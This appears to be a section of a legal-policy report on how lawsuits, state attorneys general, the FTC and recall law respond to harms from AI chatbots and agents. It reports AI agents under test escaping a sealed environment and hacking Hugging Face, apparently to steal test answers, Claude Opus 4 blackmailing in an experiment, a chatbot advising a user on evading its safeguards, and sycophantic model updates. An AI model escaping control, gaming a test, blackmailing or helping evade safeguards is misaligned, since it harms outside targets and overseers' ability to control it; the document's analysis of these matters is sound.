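The newer cases also test how indirect a cause can be. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon, blames ChatGPT's dark philosophical discussions with him. Habib told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If that were all the evidence, causation would be harder to prove than in the case brought by the Raines, who allege that ChatGPT gave their son instructions.

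### Tumbler Ridge and violence by users

Causation is even harder to prove when a user kills someone else. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her son's paranoid belief that she was a threat to him. He killed her and himself in August 2025. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge let a related suit continue alongside the state case, without deciding whether OpenAI is liable.

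The largest group of these suits comes from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and young half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. She injured dozens of other people before killing herself. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another.

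Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 April in federal court in San Francisco. Represented by Edelson PC, they accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter, and they also bring claims for wrongful death, product liability and unfair competition. They allege that a safety team at OpenAI judged the threat credible and urged the company to alert the police, but that company leaders overruled the team. On 2 September, 30 more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed their own suits.

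The September plaintiffs also alleged that the company's public relations and policy staff had blocked the referral. In Bond (2026), *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, who runs those teams, took part in the decision. OpenAI accepts that it failed to alert the police, and Altman apologised for this shortly before the first suits.

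The negligence claim depends on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. Psychotherapists are one exception. California's highest court held in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people their patients threaten. In that case, a patient had told a therapist at a California university that he planned to kill a young woman, and then killed her. OpenAI argues that it has no such duty. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that a less redacted version of its motion to dismiss became public on 7 December, weeks after the company filed it.

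OpenAI reasonably argues that it isn't a therapist and its users are not patients. A broad duty to warn could also lead companies to report many people who were only venting or writing fiction. But the plaintiffs allege that trained staff had read these particular conversations and reached a conclusion about them, which would make the violence easier to foresee than in most such cases. In the Florida State University case, by contrast, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even if a court recognises a duty in the Tumbler Ridge cases, the families must still show that a call to the police in June 2025 would probably have prevented the shooting eight months later.

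The product liability and aiding claims avoid part of this problem because they concern what ChatGPT did, not only what OpenAI failed to do. *Mother Jones* reported that the chatbot had advised Van Rootselaar on evading its safeguards and suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company counts more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 suggestions that she seek professional help in its motion.

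The two sides also disagree about updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025, which the plaintiffs say made violent content easier to get. OpenAI replies that the new version repeatedly steered Van Rootselaar towards safer answers, that she complained about it, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If OpenAI is right, a jury may wonder how much the chatbot contributed to an attack some months later, though advice she had already received could still have mattered.

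Before a jury can hear their cases, the plaintiffs have to keep them in California. In September OpenAI filed dozens of motions arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's claim that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's. The province weakened that argument in October by suing OpenAI in San Francisco. The choice of country could affect the value of every claim, since Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

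### Documents, settlements and public records

Once a suit is under way, each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, a procedure called *discovery*. This gives a bereaved parent a power that journalists and outside safety researchers lack. Discovery can work quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped her former partner stalk her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge set a deadline of eight days after she filed for OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs.

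Discovery in the wrongful death cases has been less dramatic so far. The California cases were brought together partly so they could share discovery, but the order came with a pause that delayed it. *Garcia* settled before a jury could see internal documents from Google and Character Technologies at trial. A family may reasonably prefer money and an end to the litigation, but the public learns less when a case settles.

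OpenAI tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge chat logs out of public court files. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of its request. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found that OpenAI had not shown compelling reasons for secrecy and noted that neither the Canadian police nor the province had asked for secrecy. She allowed redactions of practical advice on making weapons and ordered the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints publicly on 8 December. The complete logs remained subject to further argument.

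Journalists had uncovered much of this story before the court did. The public knew about the banned account before anyone sued, and *Mother Jones* published parts of the conversations in the autumn. Corley cited the press coverage as one reason why sealing everything made little sense. The lawsuits add access to the original records, which a jury can eventually weigh alongside sworn testimony. They also involve a judge who can overrule the company's wish for privacy.

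The prospect of a trial also puts pressure on companies to settle. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) describes March 2026 verdicts against social media companies for harm to minors in New Mexico and California state courts, which have probably increased that pressure. But it doesn't always lead to a settlement. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the 30 September suits were filed because OpenAI had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

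Lawyers' fee arrangements help explain why the suits multiply. Edelson PC works on contingency, so its clients pay nothing unless the firm recovers money for them. A grieving family can therefore afford to sue a very rich company, and the firm has a reason to look for more such families. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over consumer harm and wrongful death (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). A laboratory demonstration, however disturbing its findings, gives such a firm no payout to take a share of.

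Between June and October 2026, nine states followed the private plaintiffs and sued OpenAI. Legislators also responded; California, for example, enacted a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, a month after Adam Raine's father testified before a US Senate committee.

### Did the suits change the products?

Companies did change their chatbots around the time of these suits, but the dates support some causal claims better than others.

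| Suit | Change | Date of change | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*, October 2024 | Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats | November 2025 | Later suits, state investigations and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry |
| *Raine*, 26 August 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT | 29 September 2025 | News coverage, warnings from attorneys general and the same federal inquiry |
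| Stalking suit, 9 April 2026 | OpenAI suspended the man's account | 8 April 2026 | OpenAI had just learned of the situation |
| Tumbler Ridge, 29 April 2026 | OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards and its responses to distress | Announced by the time of the first suits | The shooting itself and the public anger that followed |

Of these lawsuits, *Raine* most plausibly caused a change. On the day Adam's parents sued, OpenAI said it would soon introduce parental controls, and it did so within five weeks. But the company must have started some of the work earlier, and the suit's effect is hard to separate from that of the publicity it brought to Adam's death.

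*Garcia* is less clearly the cause of Character.AI's most drastic step, which came thirteen months after the suit, when the company faced several families and regulators at once. The suit may still have contributed indirectly, since it prompted some of the state investigations. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI described its stronger safeguards when it responded to the April complaints, so the shooting and the criticism over the banned account are more likely to have prompted those safeguards than the complaints were.

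In the stalking case, OpenAI acted the day before the woman sued. Her suit mattered because a judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked, whereas the other changes in the table were voluntary.

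## Can consumer-protection and recall authorities act before anyone is hurt?

A family that sues over a death seeks compensation, so it has to prove a loss. Officials who enforce consumer-protection and product-safety laws usually seek other remedies, such as an order to stop, a fine or a repair, and the law often lets them act before anyone is injured. Yet the largest cases American officials have brought against chatbot companies came after users had died, and limits on their legal powers do not fully explain why the officials waited.

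### The Federal Trade Commission's two tests

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. By statute, a practice is unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers". Consumers must also be unable to reasonably avoid the injury, and the injury must outweigh any benefits to consumers or competition. A company can therefore break the law by selling a dangerous product before anyone is hurt, but the FTC has to show that injury is likely.

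The deception test is easier to meet without a victim. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to find anyone who believed the claim or lost money because of it. In April 2025, for example, it accused the company Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had put its accuracy on general-purpose text at 53%. That test result was enough without finding a student wrongly accused of cheating, and Workado agreed to stop making claims it couldn't support.

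The FTC can also act early by asking a federal court for an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. A first case often ends with an order, and the company pays a penalty only if it later breaks that order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ruled that the FTC could not use its main injunction power to get consumers their money back.

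### How likely is "likely"?

Lawyers have argued about the phrase "likely to cause" mostly in data security cases, where a company leaves information exposed and nobody knows whether a criminal has used it. The best-known case concerns LabMD, an Atlanta medical testing laboratory. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients. A security company downloaded the file in 2008, and the FTC brought a case against LabMD in 2013.

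The FTC's administrative judge dismissed the case in 2015. He read "likely" as "probable", and after seven years nobody had identified any patient who had been harmed. The commissioners overruled him in 2016. They held that a practice could be unfair if the chance of injury was low but the possible injury was very serious, and that exposing medical details was itself an injury.

A federal appeals court doubted the commissioners' reading when it suspended their order that November, since "likely" does not ordinarily describe something improbable. The court threw out the order in 2018, but mainly because the order required LabMD to have reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do or stop doing. The court never finally decided how probable an injury has to be.

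That question matters a great deal for the most serious risks from AI. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with no safety regime whose model has a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. Releasing that model could be an unfair practice under the commissioners' reading, but not under the administrative judge's, because the catastrophe would probably never happen.

The FTC had similar trouble with D-Link. In 2017 it alleged that the company's internet routers and cameras had well-known security flaws that hackers could exploit. A federal judge in California dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified one incident in which someone obtained a customer's sensitive information, and had shown at best that injury was possible. He let several of the deception claims continue, since D-Link had advertised its devices as secure. He also suggested that the FTC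 might have had a better unfairness claim if it had argued that customers paid for secure devices and received insecure ones. D-Link settled in 2019 and agreed to run a security programme.

Both cases suggest that evidence of a flaw is weak support for an unfairness claim unless the FTC can also connect the flaw to a probable loss. A more recent case, *Rytr*, involved a generative AI writing assistant that could produce customer reviews containing details the user had never supplied. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that this feature could fill the market with fake reviews, and in December it barred the company from selling any service dedicated to writing them. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that the tool also had honest uses and that the FTC was punishing Rytr for what customers might do with it.

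The dissenters' view later prevailed. In December 2025, after the Trump administration had told the FTC to review orders that might burden AI innovation, the agency set the Rytr order aside. It concluded that the original complaint had not met the legal tests for unfairness or deception and that a service's potential for misuse was not enough to condemn it. The commission's membership had changed since the original order, while the wording of the statute had not. A future commission could return to the earlier view, though any company it sued could cite the reversal.

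### What the FTC has done about chatbots

The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study of their industry, even if nobody has been hurt and it doesn't suspect an offence. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, without accusing any of them of breaking the law. It asked how they tested and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children, how they made money from users' engagement, and what they told parents.

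In October 2026, the FTC reportedly began another federal inquiry by sending OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas, writes Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy professionals' association IAPP in *A view from DC*. Each demand was more than 50 pages and asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC may want the marketing materials for a deception case, which would require comparing what the companies told customers with what they knew.

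The FTC doesn't have to show standing or injury to use its study power, so it could have asked developers about AI models' use of blackmail in simulated offices as soon as Anthropic published its results. Instead it asked about companion chatbots, a few weeks after the Raines sued and after journalists had published Meta's internal chatbot rules.

### Florida's complaint

State attorneys general enforce similar statutes and can often ask for penalties in their first case against a company. In January 2026, Kentucky filed the first state lawsuit over harm from chatbots, alleging that Character Technologies had led children to self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). On 1 June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI.

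The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman as defendants. It alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it could give false medical advice, encourage suicide and help people plan violence. Some of its ten counts depend more on an injury than others.

| Count | What Florida has to show | Does it need an injury? |
|---|---|---|
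| Unfair practices | Conduct that offends public policy and is immoral, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers | Arguably not, though Florida also pleads substantial injury |
| Unconscionable practices | Customers had no meaningful choice and the terms were unreasonably one-sided | No physical or financial injury |
| Deceptive practices | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment | Not one that has already happened |
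| Unfair collection of children's data | OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without the notice and parental consent that federal rules require | The unlawful collection is enough |
| Negligence and gross negligence (two counts) | Carelessness that caused damage | Yes |
| Design defect and failure to warn (two counts) | A dangerous product or inadequate warning that caused damage | Yes |
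| Fraudulent misrepresentation | A false claim that people relied on and that led to harm | Yes |
| Public nuisance | Harm or annoyance to the community | Harm to the public, but not to a named person |

The deception count depends least on any death. Florida objects, for example, to the claims that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and that it goes through adequate safety testing. If those claims were likely to mislead parents, they could be unlawful even if no teenager in Florida had been harmed.

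OpenAI could plausibly argue that its statement that safety is "core to our mission" is vague praise, which courts often treat as sales talk that no reasonable customer would rely on. The claim about testing is easier to check against OpenAI's records. Florida alleges that Altman personally pushed GPT-4o's release without a sufficient safety review. If that is true, the testing claim could be misleading even if no user was harmed afterwards.

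Florida nevertheless alleges injury in every consumer-protection count, including the deception count, using the same sentence about consumers who "are suffering, have suffered, and will continue to suffer". The injuries it lists include suicides, murders, addiction, cognitive decline, lost money and the public humiliation of professionals who relied on false answers. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* cites two examples, Adam Raine's death and the shooting at Florida State University. Prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation over the shooting, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

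Adam Raine lived in California, so his death is more useful as evidence that OpenAI knew about a danger and kept advertising ChatGPT as safe than as a basis for claiming that the company injured Floridians. Some of Florida's counts do not require injuries, but the state may have had several reasons to emphasise them. An injunction is easier to get if the harm is serious and continuing, a jury is more likely to be angry about a death than about an advertising claim, and the tort counts would fail without injuries.

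In its design-defect count, Florida argues that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits. Among those dangers it includes the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity, which it says OpenAI's own leaders acknowledge. It then lists dangers it calls more immediate, such as advice about self-harm. Putting extinction first is unusual, but the claim for damages will still depend on harm that has already occurred.

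Florida asks for damages, an end to the practices it describes, and limits on the collection of children's data. It also wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The penalties depend on the number of violations, not the number of victims. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court treated a misleading message to each of a million users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $10 billion. Judges have discretion over such penalties and could count violations differently, but a state could obtain a very large award without proving that anyone had been injured. In September Florida also asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models.

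### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. Fortune (2026) had reported in June that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI for information about the safety of its users, another step that does not require an injury.

The suits follow New Mexico's successful case against Meta. In March 2026 a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and in August a judge ordered $567 million in further relief. The suits against OpenAI may depend on whether the company told the truth about its product. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes the New Mexico case as the states' template and explains that the new suits are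 not mainly about product liability.

Arizona's suit against OpenAI shows that such a case can depend very little on there being a victim. The state's consumer fraud statute forbids deceptive and unfair practices "whether or not any person has in fact been misled, deceived or damaged", and Iowa's has almost the same wording. Zweifel-Keegan summarises the suit as alleging that OpenAI deceived consumers by making false statements about matters such as safety and human oversight, hiding design features that make users dependent, and failing to disclose that AI agents had escaped from badly secured tests. The suit also alleges that OpenAI acted unfairly by selling an addictive product without adequate testing and by giving unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice through ChatGPT.

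Other states added claims with different requirements. Arkansas accused OpenAI of negligence and defective design, which require an injury, and of breaking a state law on children's data, which doesn't require one. Montana relied partly on its privacy law, which restricts design features that keep minors online longer without consent. Iowa emphasised harm to older people because such harm can increase the penalties.

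OpenAI will probably argue, as Meta did, that the law protects its product's output as speech, that the people who came to harm were already in crisis, and that it has since added protections. The second argument is strong against a claim for damages, because it concerns what caused a death. It is much weaker against a deception claim, because a false statement about safety testing would be false whether or not a user was already suicidal. The new protections matter mostly to whether a court should grant an injunction. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, but the states doubt that the current version is any safer.

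The attorneys general still justified the suits by pointing to people who had been hurt. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) quotes Iowa's Brenna Bird as saying that state law allowed her to act for "the whole group of Iowans who have been hurt". Kris Kobach of Kansas argued that waiting for Congress would be foolish because harms had already occurred and more would follow. Mike Hilgers wanted a jury of Nebraskans to decide what the harm to Nebraska was. Idaho's complaint also included future harm, adding "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" to a list that included deaths and cyberattacks.

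California sued OpenAI in November. The attorney general alleges that the company endangered the public, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI both of deception and of making models that could put people at risk.

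The main statutes behind these suits let states sue over misleading safety claims even if no one has died. But deaths probably helped the attorneys general find evidence, because earlier private suits had put chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts on the public record. The Iowa petition cites several of those suits.

### Recalls of vehicles

American vehicle law is even clearer that a recall doesn't require an injury. A carmaker must recall vehicles with a safety defect, meaning one that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. Once the company decides that a defect exists, it has five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The repair must be free. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall itself.

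In the 1970s General Motors fought several recalls in court and lost some important arguments. A federal appeals court held in 1975 that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures from misuse the manufacturer should expect. Two years later the same court said the law aims to prevent injuries from known defects, so NHTSA does not have to wait for anyone to be hurt.

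Carmakers must also recall vehicles that don't meet a specific federal safety standard, and some of those standards use crash tests. If a new model fails, the company has to recall it even though only dummies were in the car. Like Kyle Johnson in the blackmail experiment, a crash-test dummy is not a real victim. The crash test differs from that experiment because a regulation specifies the test, defines failure and attaches a duty to the result.

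Recalls of self-driving taxis show how this works for software. The injuries below are those known when each company announced its recall.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the vehicles did | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | 950 | One dragged a pedestrian after hitting her | One person, seriously injured |
| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | Two hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes | None |
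| Waymo, June 2024 | 672 | One hit a utility pole | None |
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Several hit gates, chains and similar barriers | None |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Several drove past stopped school buses | None |

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her too. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled the software and estimated that, without a fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

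Cruise faced worse consequences than the recall. Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permits to run cars without drivers. The department considered the vehicles unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting information about them, because the department's officials had not at first seen video of the dragging. General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024. It is impossible to say how much of this resulted from the injury and how much from Cruise's lack of candour.

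Waymo's recalls, by contrast, caused little disruption. The company had installed the new software in its cars before it filed the recall over gates and chains. The school bus recall did not require a collision, because driving past a stopped bus while children may be crossing is dangerous in itself.

A defect can produce a recall without an injury, but an injury can still lead to a much harsher response. Waymo's mishaps were also real events on public roads, and a car that hits a pole has plainly failed in normal operation. Even if Congress extended the vehicle rules to AI models, a developer could argue that a scenario designed to leave a model no good option is not normal operation. Researchers might answer that companies should expect their models to face difficult situations, just as a carmaker should expect some owners to overload a truck.

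### Why no agency can recall a chatbot

The Consumer Product Safety Commission has similar powers over most household goods. It can seek a recall if a defect creates a substantial risk of injury to the public, which it judges by the kind of defect, the number of units sold and the severity of the risk. A company that learns of such a hazard must report it within 24 hours. Most recalls are voluntary agreements between the company and the agency, and many recall notices list no injuries.

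The statute applies to an "article" made or distributed for consumers to use at home, at school or elsewhere. That word suggests a physical object, and the agency has focused on physical dangers such as fires, falls and choking, so the statute is poorly suited to a chatbot that people use through a website. NHTSA's powers cover vehicles and their equipment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can recall some medical software, but only if the maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment, which makers of general-purpose chatbots usually deny. Florida alleges that OpenAI has promoted ChatGPT for managing users' health care, which may make that denial harder to sustain, but the FDA's rules would still cover only a medical use of the chatbot.

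No US recall statute clearly applies to a general-purpose chatbot. That would be true even if a chatbot had killed a hundred people, although their families could sue.

A developer can still withdraw a model voluntarily. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and removed it within days, after users complained. This was technically much like one of Waymo's recalls, but no recall law required OpenAI to report the defect or gave a safety agency the job of checking that the repair had worked.

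The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, allows authorities to order a recall without waiting for an injury. Consumer products must be safe, and authorities must consider a product's ability to learn and change. The regulation is less clear than the new liability directive about whether it covers software sold on its own.

### Action without an identified victim

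The same language model can fall under different laws when a company puts it inside a toy. In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund published tests of several AI toys that talk to children. The worst was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that FoloToy sold with OpenAI's GPT-4o inside. Kumma told the testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual practices in detail.

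FoloToy took its toys off sale within days of the report, although the testers had not identified a child hurt by its Kumma bear. OpenAI also cut off FoloToy's access to its models for breaking OpenAI's rules. No agency ordered the withdrawal, so it was not a legal recall, and FoloToy resumed selling the bear before the end of the month after a short safety review. The episode is good evidence that a test can make a company act quickly, but weaker evidence that it can bring lasting change.

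In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company that makes the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The authority cited press reports of tests in which the chatbot had given children inappropriate replies, and it found that the app had no real age check. It did not need to show that Replika had harmed a particular child, because European data protection law required Luka to have a legal basis for using people's data, and a contract could not provide that basis for children too young to enter into one. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million.

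Acting before anyone is hurt can itself cause harm. Around the time of the Italian order, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, and many adult users said they felt as if they had lost a partner. The company did not attribute the change to the order. Still, an authority that acts to prevent possible harm to some users should also consider how its decision will affect others.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal chatbot rules, which allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. A US senator opened an investigation the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and eleven other AI companies. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states* mentions the rules first, but also cites cases in which other companies' chatbots allegedly encouraged suicide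 and murder.

The rules would probably have caused an outcry even without a victim, because they showed what a company had decided to permit. On the same day, however, Reuters also reported the death of a cognitively impaired man who had fallen while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman. The inquiries began without an identified child victim, but officials were already worried about people whom chatbots had allegedly hurt.

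### Why the blackmail experiment is different

Kumma, Replika, Meta's chatbots and Claude Opus 4 were all on sale or in public use. The important difference is how closely the evidence about each resembled ordinary use. A parent could buy Kumma and ask it about matches that evening. Anthropic's researchers had to build an artificial scenario to produce Claude Opus 4's blackmail. That would make it hard for the FTC to show that the model was "likely" to injure customers, especially before a judge who took the same approach as the one in *D-Link*.

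The other cases also involved a clear rule or an obvious wrong. Italy could cite data protection law, and hardly anyone thinks a teddy bear should discuss sex with a child. A model's readiness to blackmail an executive is also obviously bad, but no American consumer rule specifies a test for it or the rate of blackmail that would make a model unfit for sale.

The deception test is an official's best way around these problems because it requires neither an injury nor a prediction of one. It does require a misleading claim, and Anthropic had published its results when it released the model. If a company advertised an office assistant that would never threaten anyone, but its own unpublished tests had found that the assistant often did, those tests could be the main evidence against the company, as independent testing was against Workado. The company could avoid such a case by publishing the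 results, or by promising nothing specific about safety.

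## What did the law do when AI agents under test reached real targets?

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into a real company's servers during a test. Unlike Claude Opus 4's misbehavior in the blackmail experiment, this affected a real target. Over the next three months, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed other cases in which models had acted on real websites and accounts.

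These incidents are the closest thing to an experiment on the legal explanation, because most of the misconduct began in testing but reached someone outside. If laboratory demonstrations lead to no legal action because they have no victim, lawsuits and official demands should follow once there is a victim, and the worst-hurt victims should have the strongest claims. The comparison is rough because the incidents also differed in news coverage and in how much legal trouble the company already faced.

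### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it earlier that week, according to Fortune (2026). Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from its own agents.

OpenAI had been testing how well agents using GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally keep its models from dangerous hacking. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sealed environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents acting together in an attack that lasted roughly two and a half days.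 In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues cite Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 actions.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI says it did not realise it had lost control of the agents until days later, after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The agents had also got into accounts on four other services, which OpenAI did not name. These companies had to spend time and money on the break-ins, though the total is unclear. Nobody was physically hurt.

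Hugging Face has the most obvious grievance but appears not to have sued. In its first announcement, OpenAI presented the two companies as partners in responding to the incident.

### What officials did

Members of Congress reacted quickly. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 31 July to ask how rigorously it secured and monitored its tests. Members of a Senate subcommittee also sent letters to Sam Altman, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Park (2026) reported in *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI* that the House cybersecurity subcommittee had asked for a briefing.

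Such letters are only requests, because a single member of Congress cannot force a company to hand over documents. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked OpenAI to release its logs. The company replied on 31 August by pointing him to a conference presentation, a blog post and assessments by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. In a follow-up letter from his office, Casar called the response "insufficient".

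State attorneys general have more power. On 3 August fifteen of them, all Republicans, sent OpenAI a *preservation demand*, a warning to keep evidence because a lawsuit may follow. A court can punish a company that ignores the warning and destroys documents. The demand covered eleven kinds of material, including records of earlier break-ins by OpenAI's models and any warnings about inadequate safeguards. The attorneys general also told OpenAI not to retaliate against whistleblowers, and asked it to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show the tests were under control. They had no court order, so OpenAI was free to continue the tests.

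The letter does not identify an injured resident of any of the fifteen states. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and they cited an "imminent risk" to their citizens as the reason for urgency. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Unlike the letter, a subpoena is legally binding unless a court narrows it or sets it aside.

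The first lawsuit came from a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's computer-crime law. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the suit's central argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

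California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the most ambitious case on 16 November. He had already served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, as Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported. He complains that the company answered with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI did admit to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

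Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the conduct. None of this would compensate Hugging Face, but the state has less to prove than Hugging Face would. Under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, while the attorney general can sue even if nobody has.

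The nuisance claim is harder because OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company, however serious, is a private wrong. Bonta answers that anyone with a computer on the internet could be next, and that people should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments. The Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The company also says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified.

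Bonta's deception argument depends most directly on the agents' escape. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. The intrusion is strong evidence that this assurance was false, regardless of how much it harmed Hugging Face. The assurance might have been true if the agents had tried to attack a company but stayed inside the sealed environment.

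### Other real targets

OpenAI's agents also attacked RubyGems, a service programmers use to download shared code, and got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Florida cited both incidents, along with attempted hacks of US government websites, when it asked a court on 28 September to restrict OpenAI's development of new models.

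Bonta is probably referring to the same incidents when he mentions attacks on databases of widely used code and on foreign government databases of sensitive health information. But he doesn't name the targets, and a statistics portal may not contain patient records. The losses are unclear. In American law, the two incidents have mattered mainly as evidence that Hugging Face was not an isolated case.

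The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had problems with models from two companies. On 4 August it disclosed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had twice taken unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. The Office of Rep. Casar raised this with OpenAI and noted that the agents had not needed to take either action to complete their task.

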